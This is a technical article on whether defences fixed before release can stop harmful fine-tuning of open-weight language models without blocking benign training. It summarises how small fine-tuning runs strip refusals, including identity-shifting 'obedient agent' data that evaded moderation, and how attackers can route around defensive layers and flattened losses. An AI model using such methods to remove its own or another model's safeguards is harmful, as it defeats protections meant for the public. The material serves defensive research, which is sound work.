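# Whether gradient descent can tell harmful from benign fine-tuning updates

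## Fine-tuning, gradients and defences fixed before release

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on new data. Companies and researchers use it to adapt large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to narrower jobs such as sorting support tickets or writing in a house style. Fine-tuning for a legitimate purpose is called benign, while harmful fine-tuning is intended to remove a model's safeguards or give it a dangerous ability. Anyone can download and train the parameters of an open-weight model, and no company controls that training. Several research groups have therefore tried to alter the parameters before release so that harmful fine-tuning becomes slow or self-defeating. Such a change is a release-time defence, made once and with no control over later training. These defences are difficult to design because legitimate users train the same parameters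 with the same algorithm.

### One step of gradient descent

A language model computes a probability for each possible continuation of a text, and its parameters, or weights, determine those probabilities. Training needs a set of examples and a loss, a single number that is high when the model gives the wanted answers a low probability. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, use the standard loss for chat models. Each example $i$ has a system prompt $s_i$ (the standing instructions), a user message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$, and the loss for weights $\theta$ is

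$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i; \theta).$$

A target answer with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. One with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is the vector of partial derivatives of the loss, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t).$$

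Each step of gradient descent subtracts the learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient from the current weights. For example, a toy model with one weight and the loss $(\theta-3)^2$ has a gradient of −6 at $\theta=0$, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6 and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. More steps bring the weight closer to 3. With a learning rate above 1, each step overshoots 3 and lands farther from it than it started, so the loss grows. Real training computes the gradient on a small batch of examples at a time, and popular optimisers such as AdamW rescale it separately for each weight, but the principle is the same.

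Gradient descent computes each update from the current weights, a learning rate and a loss on some data. The user's purpose is not an input, so a toxicologist and a poisoner who start from the same weights and train on the same file with the same settings get the same model, apart from random variation in the run. Differences between harmful and benign fine-tuning can affect the update only through the data and the loss computed on it. A defence fixed before release can change the starting weights, and sometimes the layers around them, and so change the gradients that later data produce, but it cannot detect or change the user's intentions.

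Attackers and ordinary users also share a way to fine-tune with less compute, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer applies $W_0 + BA$. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, later found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but falls behind once the data exceed what the thin matrices can store. Datasets that undo safeguards can be tiny, so this limit is little obstacle to such attacks.

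### Hosted services and open weights

In a hosted fine-tuning service, the provider keeps the weights. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes the usual arrangement, in which the customer uploads a file of at least ten examples and OpenAI trains the model. OpenAI then tests the model in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many answers fail in any of them. The provider can inspect the data, choose the training method, add its own examples and withhold the finished model. It can also link the job to an account.

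OpenAI is closing this service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Hosted training continues elsewhere. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes Tinker, a service on which users fine-tune open-weight models through Python calls while Thinking Machines manages the hardware. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company put its own first model, Inkling, on Tinker and also released the full weights for download. The same model can therefore be both hosted and downloadable, and checks on the hosted copy do not apply to downloaded copies.

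In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender can intervene only at step $t=0$, before the attacker trains the downloaded copy. The intervention should maximise the number of training steps that a harmful use requires. The attacker then chooses the data, learning rate, optimiser and length of training, and may also edit the architecture. They exclude attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch or to distil one (train a new model to imitate the old). Even against the remaining attackers, they write, no known method definitively prevents the training of open weights for harmful ends. They distinguish motivated attackers from people who would remove a safeguard by accident, and a defence that only slows training may be worth having against accidents.

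Experiments simulate the hosted and open-weight settings quite differently, so it matters which one a reported number comes from. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tests both. In its hosted test, a user submits 1,000 examples, of which 20% are harmful by default and the rest come from a benign task. The same training run is used to measure both accuracy on the benign task and the harmful score, which is the share of responses to malicious prompts that a classifier labels harmful. In the open-weight test, the attacker trains only on harmful data and varies the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the data), while separate runs measure how well the model learns harmless tasks. With the same defence on the same base model, Llama-2-7B, the harmful score was 3.72% in the default hosted test and 50.21% after 50 epochs of the open-weight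 attack.

### What the safeguards consist of

Developers protect a model in two main ways. They train it to refuse harmful requests, which leaves its knowledge in place, or they try to ensure it lacks dangerous knowledge. For the second, they either filter the original training data or use "unlearning", which is further training that suppresses or removes a body of knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, favour unlearning, arguing that clever prompts can bypass refusals but that a model without the knowledge can reveal little even then. They concede that users may restore hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning, and that much scientific knowledge, especially in cybersecurity, is as useful to defenders as to attackers.

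If a model has harmful knowledge but refuses to share it, an attacker only has to train it to comply. If the model lacks the knowledge, the attacker has to teach or restore it, which requires data that contain the knowledge or at least prompt its recovery. Training that restores knowledge a model was made to lose is called relearning. There is no reason to assume that training for compliance and training for knowledge produce similar gradients, or that one defence handles both.

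In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that very little fine-tuning can undo a chat model's refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, then tested both on 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share with the worst grade. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised that rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, for less than $0.20, and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2, in five gradient steps. With 50 examples, the Llama-2 rate was 80.3%. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the models had not just memorised them.

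Two further experiments in the same study matter more for telling harmful from benign updates, because training data that looked benign still moved the models' weights towards compliance with harmful requests. In the first, the ten training examples contained nothing toxic. They gave the model a new identity as an "absolutely obedient agent" and showed it carrying out innocent requests. The harmfulness rate still reached 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2, and none of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged the data. The second experiment used ordinary public datasets of instructions and answers. One pass through one dataset, Alpaca, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Another, Dolly, produced somewhat smaller rises. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness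 may conflict with it, but they do not decide between the two.

### The test sets

Five datasets recur in the experiments on this question.

- BeaverTails, from Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, holds more than 330,000 annotated question-and-answer pairs, marked safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm; researchers use the unsafe pairs as attack data and a classifier trained on the set to compute harmful scores.
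- WMDP, the benchmark of Li and colleagues, tests hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry with four-option multiple-choice questions (4,157 in the first version, 3,668 in later papers), so that pure guessing scores 25%.
- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, is a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems in words.
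- SST2 consists of sentences from film reviews, which the model has to label positive or negative.
- AGNews consists of short news items, which the model has to sort into four topics.

Both harm measures are proxies. BeaverTails labels each question and answer as a pair, so a harmful question with a responsible answer counts as safe. Annotators agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label about 82% of the time. WMDP's questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and topics close to it, to avoid publishing the dangerous knowledge itself. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge a weapon-maker needs, but Li and colleagues point out that a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine what it knows.

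### Four demands on a defence

The usual criteria for a successful defence come from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), which sets four conditions for calling a model "immunized".

Resistance comes first. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness $f$ and a threshold $\phi$, the most harm they will accept. Write $M^*_{\theta[t]}$ for the defended model after $t$ steps of training on harmful data $D_{\text{harmful}}$. Resistance is strong if

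$$f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t,$$

that is, if no amount of training crosses the line. It is weak if the attacker does cross the line eventually but needs many steps, ideally more than they can pay for. The condition covers new harmful abilities as well as the removal of refusals. Present defences offer the weak kind at best. In the open-weight test of Nguyen and colleagues, the harmful scores of three defended models ranged from 1% to 43% after five epochs, and after 100 epochs all three lay between 52% and 56%.

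Stability means that the defended model, as released, performs about as well on harmless tasks as the undefended one. Ordinary benchmarks can measure this without further training.

A defence must generalize because the defender will not have the attacker's data. A defence built on one sample of harmful text should hold against a different sample from the same domain, and preferably against samples from other domains, such as harmful question-answering when the defender prepared for toxic prose. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues leave open how much generalization to expect across domains.

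Trainability, the fourth condition, requires that legitimate users can still train the defended model. On a harmless dataset $D_{\text{ok}}$, the defended model should reach about the same performance in $t_1$ steps as the undefended model reaches in $t_2$, with $|t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon$ for some small tolerance $\epsilon$. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues call this condition optional, since a model that nobody can train is still safe from harmful training. In practice, however, it is necessary. As they note, a defence that blocks harmless training would create strong social pressure to undo it, and a removal method published by well-meaning users would work for attackers too.

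The definition is also stricter than most tests of it. It covers any "arbitrarily chosen" harmless dataset, which includes vaccine research as well as film reviews, and it counts training steps, whereas experiments often report only accuracy at the end of training. The paper recommends tasks on which the model does badly before training, because high accuracy on a task it could nearly do already is weak evidence of learning. The results of Nguyen and colleagues varied by task. Their defended model came within half a point of the undefended one on SST2 and beat it on AGNews, but on GSM8K, much the hardest of the three, it reached 15.97%, compared with 18.17% for the undefended model. None of these tasks is close to the subjects that a defence is meant to guard.

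It is hard to make one set of weights, fixed before release, both resist harmful fine-tuning and remain trainable for benign purposes when the update rule does not depend on who is training or why. Either property is easy to achieve alone. Weights that no optimiser can move are perfectly resistant, and leaving a model undefended keeps it fully trainable.

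## The argument that slowing harmful training slows all training

The case against a selective release-time defence rests on three premises:

1. A release-time defence can act only through the released model.
2. Harmful and benign training need movement in the same directions.
3. Whatever impedes a direction impedes every task that needs it.

If the premises hold, making a model resist harmful training also makes it less trainable. A direction in weight space is a particular combination of increases and decreases across all the weights. The argument also relies on an unstated assumption that a defence that acts through the model works by impeding directions. Most of the argument's weaknesses are in that assumption and in the word "need".

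### What a fixed defence can respond to

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. Whoever hosts the training can intervene at every step, and the method in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) does so by resolving conflicts between gradients as they arise. It kept the average harmful score at 4.02% across training sets containing 5% to 25% harmful data. Developers of open-weight models have no such control, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) tells them to plan for everything a downloader might do to the weights, including direct edits, pruning and merging with other models.

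A defence that acts only through the model can still react to the data, however. A model computes its activations from its input, and the gradient depends on those activations, so a component fixed before release can pass gradients for some inputs and block them for others. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, built such a component. Their added layer takes a hidden state $h$, written as a row vector, and outputs

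$$O(h) = \big((hW)h^{\mathsf T}\big)h,$$

where $W$ is a fixed matrix that later training does not change. The gradient that flows back through this layer is a sum of three terms, each with a factor $hW$ or $hW^{\mathsf T}$. Huang and colleagues choose $W$ so that both factors are zero for a set of known harmful examples. Those examples then send no training signal to the layers below. In practice the layer blocks the signal whenever a measure of the size of $hW$ falls under a threshold, which extends the block to similar harmful examples. A second added part reverses the layer's effect on the forward computation, so the model's answers stay almost the same.

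In six combinations of model and dataset, harmful training left the attack success rate close to its level before release. Most safe examples still got through on the easier data, though the trade-off was clearer on unsafe samples from BeaverTails. These results depend on the attacker leaving the added parts in place. Huang and colleagues assume a "partially protected" release, exclude attacks that delete, bypass or replace the protected component, and limit the attacker to about 100 harmful examples and a single GPU. Ordinary downloadable weights have no such protection, and deleting both added parts would restore the original model because they cancel out in the forward computation. In a fully open release, the dependence on data must therefore be in weights that the attacker wants to keep.

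### How a step on one task changes the loss on another

Let $\mathcal{L}_H$ be the loss on harmful data and $\mathcal{L}_B$ the loss on benign data, with gradients $g_H$ and $g_B$ at the current weights $\theta$. A harmful training step moves the weights to $\theta - \eta g_H$. Expanding the benign loss around $\theta$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}_B(\theta - \eta g_H) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) - \eta\, g_H \cdot g_B + O(\eta^2).$$

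For a small learning rate, the harmful step therefore changes the benign loss by about minus the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, derive this identity for pairs of training examples. There are three cases:

- If $g_H \cdot g_B$ is positive, the harmful step lowers the benign loss, so harmful training teaches the model some of the benign task.
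- If it is zero, the harmful step leaves the benign loss unchanged to first order.
- If it is negative, the harmful step raises the benign loss and damages the benign task.

Researchers on continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another, call the positive case transfer and the negative case interference. The usage follows *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018).

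The identity describes how training on one task spills over into another. It gives no price for a defence, but a little more algebra does. Imagine a defence that prevents all movement along $g_H$ and leaves every other direction free. A benign step then loses its component along $g_H$, and its first-order progress falls from $\eta\|g_B\|^2$ to

$$\eta\,\|g_B\|^2\,(1 - c^2),$$

where $c$ is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Benign training loses 1% of its progress at an alignment of 0.1, 25% at 0.5 and 81% at 0.9. Partial overlap thus has a partial cost, which is far below proportional when the overlap is small. The sign of $c$ makes no difference, since opposed gradients lie along the same line and a defence that stops movement on that line hinders both tasks.

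The same calculation shows that harmful training does not need to follow the harmful gradient exactly. Blocking that direction does not stop the training, because the loss usually falls in many other directions too. *Safety Anchor* (2026) proves a version of this for a weight matrix $W$. Suppose the attacker picks a random input direction $A$, holds it fixed and trains only the vector $B$ in the update $\Delta W = BA^{\mathsf T}$. The gradient for $B$ is $(\nabla_W\mathcal{L})A$. If the full gradient is nonzero, this product is almost surely nonzero too, so some choice of $B$ lowers the harmful loss. An attacker can therefore train outside the directions that a defence has blocked, as long as part of the harmful gradient lies outside them. The proof covers only a first step, but in the paper's experiments such training did restore harmful capabilities.

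Harmful training needs some way to reduce the loss, but rarely a particular one. This makes premise 2 false as worded, but it also makes defence harder. If an attacker can take many routes, a defence that works by blocking has to block most of them, which makes it more likely to block benign training too.

The first-order identity has two limits that matter in practice. One concerns skills the model has already mastered. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, writes the change in a task's loss after an update $\Delta$ of any size as

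$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_B = g_B\cdot\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\mathsf T}\bar{H}_B\,\Delta,$$

where $\bar{H}_B$ is a weighted average of the Hessian of the benign loss along the path between the old weights and the new. For a fully learned task $g_B$ is zero, and the first term disappears. The inner product is then zero for every possible harmful step, yet harmful training can still damage the skill through the curvature term. A low gradient alignment is weak evidence of independence if the benign task was one the model could already do.

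The optimiser is the other limit. Adam and its variant AdamW divide a running average of each weight's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so the step no longer points along $-g_H$. The identity still holds if $g_H$ is replaced by the direction of Adam's actual step, but an inner product of raw gradients can mislead. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each training example contributed to a model's performance by retraining on random subsets, once with plain gradient descent and once with Adam. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.06.

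### Shared weights without shared directions

Two fine-tuning runs can move the same weight matrices in different directions. Premise 2 probably sounds obvious because every fine-tuning run on a model changes the same matrices.

Take one linear layer, which multiplies an input activation $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and consider a single token (a word or piece of a word). Let $d$ be the error signal, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weights is the outer product $dx^{\mathsf T}$, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $d_i x_j$. For two tokens, the inner product of the gradients factorises:

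$$\langle d_1x_1^{\mathsf T},\, d_2x_2^{\mathsf T}\rangle = (d_1\cdot d_2)(x_1\cdot x_2).$$

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) uses this structure to compute inner products efficiently, without storing a separate gradient for each example. Ding and colleagues write the inner product for a whole network as a sum of such products, one for each layer.

Suppose the two activations overlap but the outputs need to change in partly opposite ways:

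$$x_1=(1,0),\quad x_2=(0.6,0.8),\quad d_1=(1,0),\quad d_2=(-0.6,0.8).$$

The activations have an inner product of 0.6 and the error signals one of −0.6, so the gradients have an inner product of −0.36. Writing out the matrices confirms it:

$$d_1x_1^{\mathsf T}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad d_2x_2^{\mathsf T}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.36&-0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four vectors have length 1, so −0.36 is also the gradient alignment. A step on the first token with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the loss on the second by about 0.036. Tokens with similar internal representations can therefore have opposed gradients, so showing that harmful and benign prompts produce similar activations does not establish premise 2.

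The inner product can also be zero when an update changes every weight. With $x_1=(1,1)$ and $x_2=(1,-1)$, a training step on the second token subtracts a multiple of $d_2x_2^{\mathsf T}$ from $W$. If neither entry of $d_2$ is zero, all four weights change, but the layer's output for $x_1$ does not, because $x_2\cdot x_1=0$. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) describes a training method based on this, which keeps updates for a new task orthogonal to the layer inputs of earlier tasks so that the network's outputs on those tasks do not change.

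Training data can thus affect the update through the inputs, which determine $x$, and through the desired outputs, which help determine $d$. In language models the outputs may matter more for the sign. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, apply the factorisation to the readout, the final layer that turns a hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. There the error signal is the model's predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the desired token and 0 elsewhere. They note that hidden states of different texts typically have a positive inner product, so whether two tokens conflict at this layer depends mainly on the error signals. The layers below add a term in which the readout weights couple different vocabulary items.

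To see how this affects refusals, suppose a model can begin its reply only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and on a harmful prompt it gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1. Training it to comply produces the error signal $(0.9,-0.9)$, while training it to refuse the same prompt produces $(-0.1,0.1)$. The input is the same and the inner product of the error signals is −0.18, so the gradients are opposed. On a harmless request that the model already answers with "Sure" with probability 0.9, further training on that answer produces $(0.1,-0.1)$, which has an inner product of +0.18 with the error signal for harmful compliance. If the hidden states for the two prompts also have a positive inner product, training on the harmless request slightly trains the model to comply with the harmful one. The "absolutely obedient agent" examples of Qi and colleagues, which contained nothing toxic, may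 have worked partly this way.

Real examples contain many tokens, so the inner product of two examples' gradients at a layer is a sum over all pairs of tokens, and the terms can have different signs. For two texts, the terms might be positive for the opening words and negative for the technical content. The factorisation doesn't determine the sign of the sum for harmful and benign data in general, so it has to be measured.

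### Blocking a direction and flattening a loss

Some defences fit premise 3 exactly. SpecDef enlarges selected singular values of the weight matrices and adds a compensating layer to keep the model's answers the same. It uses no harmful or benign dataset to decide which training to hinder, and Rosati and colleagues, who developed it, acknowledge that it "prevents training on all distributions". They leave limiting the effect to particular data for future work.

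But each loss has its own slope along a given direction, and a defence can flatten one loss while leaving another steep. In a model with one weight, at $\theta=0$, the harmful loss might have a slope of −0.01 and the benign loss a slope of −1. Increasing the weight reduces both losses, so the gradient alignment is 1, the highest possible. With a learning rate of 0.1, a harmful step moves the weight by 0.001 and a benign step moves it by 0.1. Harmful training is therefore a hundred times slower than benign training, even though premise 2 holds in full.

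Nguyen and colleagues try to create this situation in large models. A small step of length $\rho$ along the negative harmful gradient lowers the harmful loss by roughly $\rho\|g_H\|$. They train the model before release to make that drop small, which puts the released weights on a plateau of the harmful loss. They also try to increase the condition number of the harmful Hessian. Their analysis assumes a strongly convex loss, where a gradient step is guaranteed to lower the loss if the learning rate is below $2/\sigma_{\max}$, with $\sigma_{\max}$ the Hessian's largest singular value. Raising $\sigma_{\max}$ therefore limits how far an attacker can compensate for a small gradient with a larger learning rate.

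Without the plateau, curvature would not be enough to guarantee slow training. The standard result behind condition-number defences gives only an upper bound on the remaining distance to the optimum, so training can be much faster than the bound implies. For example, the loss $\tfrac12(100a^2+b^2)$ has a condition number of 100, but from $a=1$, $b=0$, one step with a learning rate of 0.01 reaches the minimum. A badly conditioned loss slows training only if some of the remaining distance lies along a flat direction, which may not be true of an attacker's starting point.

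A plateau describes the loss only near the released weights, and training moves the weights. In the one-weight example, a benign user who trains the model to $\theta=1$ may end up where the harmful loss is steep. Adam also weakens the protection. If a plateau multiplies every harmful gradient by 0.01, the numerator and denominator of Adam's step shrink by the same factor, so the step stays almost as long as before. The loss still falls slowly at first because the slope is small, but the weights cross the plateau at close to normal speed. The remaining protection depends on the plateau's width and on how noisy the gradients are. Premise 3 is therefore false as a general law, although the exceptions may hold only near the starting point.

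### Cost to users and erosion of the safeguard

Discussions of the overlap between harmful and benign updates often conflate two conclusions. One is that a safeguard that slows an attacker's training also slows training for benign users. The other is that benign training, which the defender means to permit, can undo the safeguard.

The first-order identity supports the erosion claim directly. Exchanging the two tasks gives

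$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_H \approx -\eta\, g_B\cdot g_H,$$

with the same inner product as before. If it is positive, a benign step lowers the harmful loss, whether or not the model has a defence. The rise in harmful answers that Qi and colleagues found after fine-tuning on Alpaca is erosion of this kind. The claim about cost needs more than a positive inner product, since it also depends on how the defence works, and the one-weight example had complete overlap with no cost to the benign user.

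A defense can hinder benign fine-tuning, and benign fine-tuning can erode a model's safeguards, but each problem can occur without the other. An undefended chat model doesn't hinder benign users, but they may accidentally weaken its refusals. A model that nobody can train keeps its safeguards but is useless for benign fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reports a less extreme case, a Llama-3-8B model defended against training in hazardous biology and chemistry. After fine-tuning on economics texts, its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%. Its accuracy on the hazardous subjects rose from 28.1% to 30.1%, where guessing would give 25%, so the safeguards eroded only slightly in this run. These figures show that the defended model could learn economics, but they don't include an undefended model, so they can't show whether the defense slowed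 learning. Economics was also deliberately chosen as an unrelated subject, and fine-tuning on benign biology texts would be a harder test of whether the model can learn while keeping its safeguards.

A separate line of work tries to prevent benign fine-tuning from eroding safety. One such method, RSN-Tune, identifies neurons that are consistently active on harmful queries, excludes those that also matter for general tasks, and trains the remaining ones on refusals. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of stress tests for safeguards, found no evidence that RSN-Tune helped, either in a new implementation or with the original code.

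### Three strengths of the claim

"Harmful and benign training overlap" can mean three things, and they differ in how much they rule out.

The argument is strongest when harmful and benign users train on identical data. If a toxicologist and a poisoner train on the same file, their updates are the same apart from random variation, so no detector, layer or change to the starting weights can separate them. This needs no experiment and has no exceptions, but it applies only when the data are identical. Such overlap seems most likely in dual-use fields such as virology. How often it happens also depends on what counts as harm, which *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* leaves the defender to define.

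A weaker claim is that harmful and benign data come from different but overlapping distributions. Separation is then possible but imperfect. A standard result in statistics limits any rule that blocks training examples one at a time. The share of harmful examples it blocks minus the share of benign examples it blocks cannot exceed the total variation distance between the distributions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.7, a rule that blocks 95% of harmful examples must block at least 25% of benign ones. A limit of this kind applies to the threshold in Huang and colleagues' layer. A host can do better by judging an uploaded file as a whole, because a thousand examples together usually provide more evidence than any one of them.

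Störk finds a similar division in continual learning, for models that train only a final linear layer on fixed features. Such a model can learn a second task without losing any of the first if the two tasks use orthogonal sets of feature directions. If they share a direction but need different weights along it, some loss is unavoidable. Störk studies forgetting, so his result is only an analogy for resistance to training. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer parallel. It shows that, in linear models, how far one task can be slowed while another is eased depends on the angles between the main directions of the two datasets.

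In its weakest version, the argument is that harmful and benign gradients overlap in the models people train today. Gradient alignment depends on the weights as well as the data, so overlap measured in one model doesn't show how much another must have. Fort and colleagues saw alignment change during ordinary training of a small image classifier on a fixed set of images. Gradients from different classes had no consistent alignment at the start, became more aligned as the network learned, and lost that alignment once it began to overfit.

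A defender can try to change the alignment between harmful and benign gradients. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) add the cosine between the two gradients to the loss they minimise before release. This pushes the gradients towards opposite directions, so that a harmful step raises the benign loss and an attacker damages the model while training it. Because the identity is symmetric, benign steps should then raise the harmful loss, which would reduce erosion. However, Wang and colleagues create this opposition at the released weights and for their own samples of harmful and benign text, so it may not hold for an attacker with different data or for a benign user a few hundred steps into training.

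## An exact answer for linear models

Linear models are simple enough that we can calculate exactly how selective a release-time defence can be. Zheng and colleagues studied a model that turns each input into linear features, on which a user trains one new layer. How fast that layer trains depends on the curvature of the loss, and the defender can change the curvature by different amounts for harmful and benign data. How the two datasets are spread out limits how much those amounts can differ.

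### Curvature and the speed of gradient descent

The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. It is the matrix of second derivatives, with $\partial^2\mathcal{L}/\partial w_i\,\partial w_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. The loss $\tfrac12(100a^2+b^2)$ from the previous section has the Hessian $\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$, with 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the curvature of the loss is a hundred times greater along $a$ than along $b$.

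A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $a$ by $1-100\eta$ and $b$ by $1-\eta$. If $\eta$ is above 0.02, $a$ grows in magnitude with every step and training fails. At $\eta=0.01$, $a$ reaches zero in one step, but $b$ shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 459 steps to lose 99% of its starting value. The sharp curvature along $a$ limits the learning rate, which slows progress along $b$, where the curvature is low.

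Other quadratic losses behave in the same way along suitably chosen axes. *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017) derives this by measuring the error along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, which are perpendicular directions that gradient descent treats independently. After $t$ steps, the error along the $i$-th eigenvector is $(1-\eta\sigma_i)^t$ times its starting value, where $\sigma_i$ is the curvature in that direction. (For a convex loss these curvatures are both the eigenvalues and the singular values of the Hessian.) The condition number compares the extremes:

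$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

The ratio $\kappa$ matters more than the size of the curvature, because a user can change the learning rate to compensate for a loss that is uniformly too steep or too flat. When $\kappa$ is large, no single learning rate suits both the steepest and the flattest directions.

The standard convergence bound covers strongly convex losses, those whose curvature stays above some positive $\sigma_{\min}$ everywhere. If the curvature also stays below $\sigma_{\max}$, gradient descent with a learning rate of $1/\sigma_{\max}$ satisfies

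$$\|w_t-w^*\|^2 \le \left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t\|w_0-w^*\|^2,$$

where $w_0$ is the starting point, $w_t$ the weights after $t$ steps and $w^*$ the optimum. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, proves the bound and deduces that $2\kappa\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ steps are enough to reduce the distance from $R$ to $\varepsilon$. The guaranteed number of steps is thus proportional to the condition number. The best fixed learning rate, $2/(\sigma_{\min}+\sigma_{\max})$, improves the guarantee to a factor of $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ per step, which is still close to 1 when $\kappa$ is large. A large condition number does not by itself ensure slow training, as the start at $b=0$ in the previous section showed.

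### One feature map and two datasets

In the model of Zheng and colleagues, a square matrix $T$ turns an input $x$ into the features $x^{\mathsf T}T$. The defender chooses $T$ before release. The attacker keeps it fixed and trains a new linear layer $w$ on top, a procedure known as linear probing. If $X_H$ holds the attacker's inputs, one per row, and $Y$ the outputs the attacker wants, the loss is

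$$\|X_H T w - Y\|^2.$$

Apart from a factor of 2, which does not affect the condition number, the Hessian of this loss with respect to $w$ is

$$H_H = T^{\mathsf T}K_H T,\qquad K_H = X_H^{\mathsf T}X_H.$$

Zheng and colleagues call $K_H$ the data covariance. It measures how widely the inputs spread in each direction. For a unit vector $u$, $u^{\mathsf T}K_H u$ is the sum of the squared components of the inputs along $u$. The benign task has its own covariance $K_P$ and Hessian $H_P = T^{\mathsf T}K_P T$, where P stands for pre-training because the benign task is the one the original model learned.

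The same $T$ appears in both Hessians, so the defender cannot adjust one without affecting the other. Neither Hessian depends on the target outputs $Y$, so two tasks with the same inputs and different outputs have the same condition number whatever $T$ is. A defence that works through the condition number can therefore distinguish tasks only by their inputs. Gradient descent may still take different numbers of steps on two tasks with the same inputs, because the outputs determine where the optimum lies and how much of the starting distance is along flat directions.

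Zheng and colleagues call the model immunized if $T$ meets three conditions:

1. The condition number of the harmful task is much larger with $T$ than on the raw inputs, so $\kappa(T^{\mathsf T}K_HT)\gg\kappa(K_H)$.
2. The condition number of the benign task is no larger than on the raw inputs, so $\kappa(T^{\mathsf T}K_PT)\le\kappa(K_P)$.
3. The best performance on the benign task with $T$ is about as good as with any other feature map.

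Any invertible $T$ meets the third condition exactly. If the weights $w_0$ work well on the raw inputs, the weights $T^{-1}w_0$ make the same predictions from the features. An attacker can adjust the weights in the same way, so an invertible $T$ removes no harmful ability and can only change how long gradient descent takes to learn it. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* calls this weak resistance.

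### The limit on selectivity

Zheng and colleagues do not calculate how far apart the two condition numbers can be, but a limit follows from their Hessians in a few lines. For each direction $u$, compare the spread of the harmful data with that of the benign data, and suppose that the ratio always lies between two positive numbers $a$ and $b$:

$$a \le \frac{u^{\mathsf T}K_H u}{u^{\mathsf T}K_P u} \le b\qquad\text{for every } u\neq 0.$$

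Now take any invertible $T$ and any vector $v$ of length 1, and let $u=Tv$. Then $v^{\mathsf T}H_Hv = u^{\mathsf T}K_Hu$ and $v^{\mathsf T}H_Pv = u^{\mathsf T}K_Pu$, so

$$a\,v^{\mathsf T}H_Pv \;\le\; v^{\mathsf T}H_Hv \;\le\; b\,v^{\mathsf T}H_Pv.$$

The largest value of $v^{\mathsf T}Hv$ over all such $v$ is $\sigma_{\max}$ and the smallest is $\sigma_{\min}$. The largest harmful curvature is therefore at most $b$ times the largest benign curvature, and the smallest harmful curvature is at least $a$ times the smallest benign one. Dividing gives

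$$\kappa(H_H) \le \frac{b}{a}\,\kappa(H_P).$$

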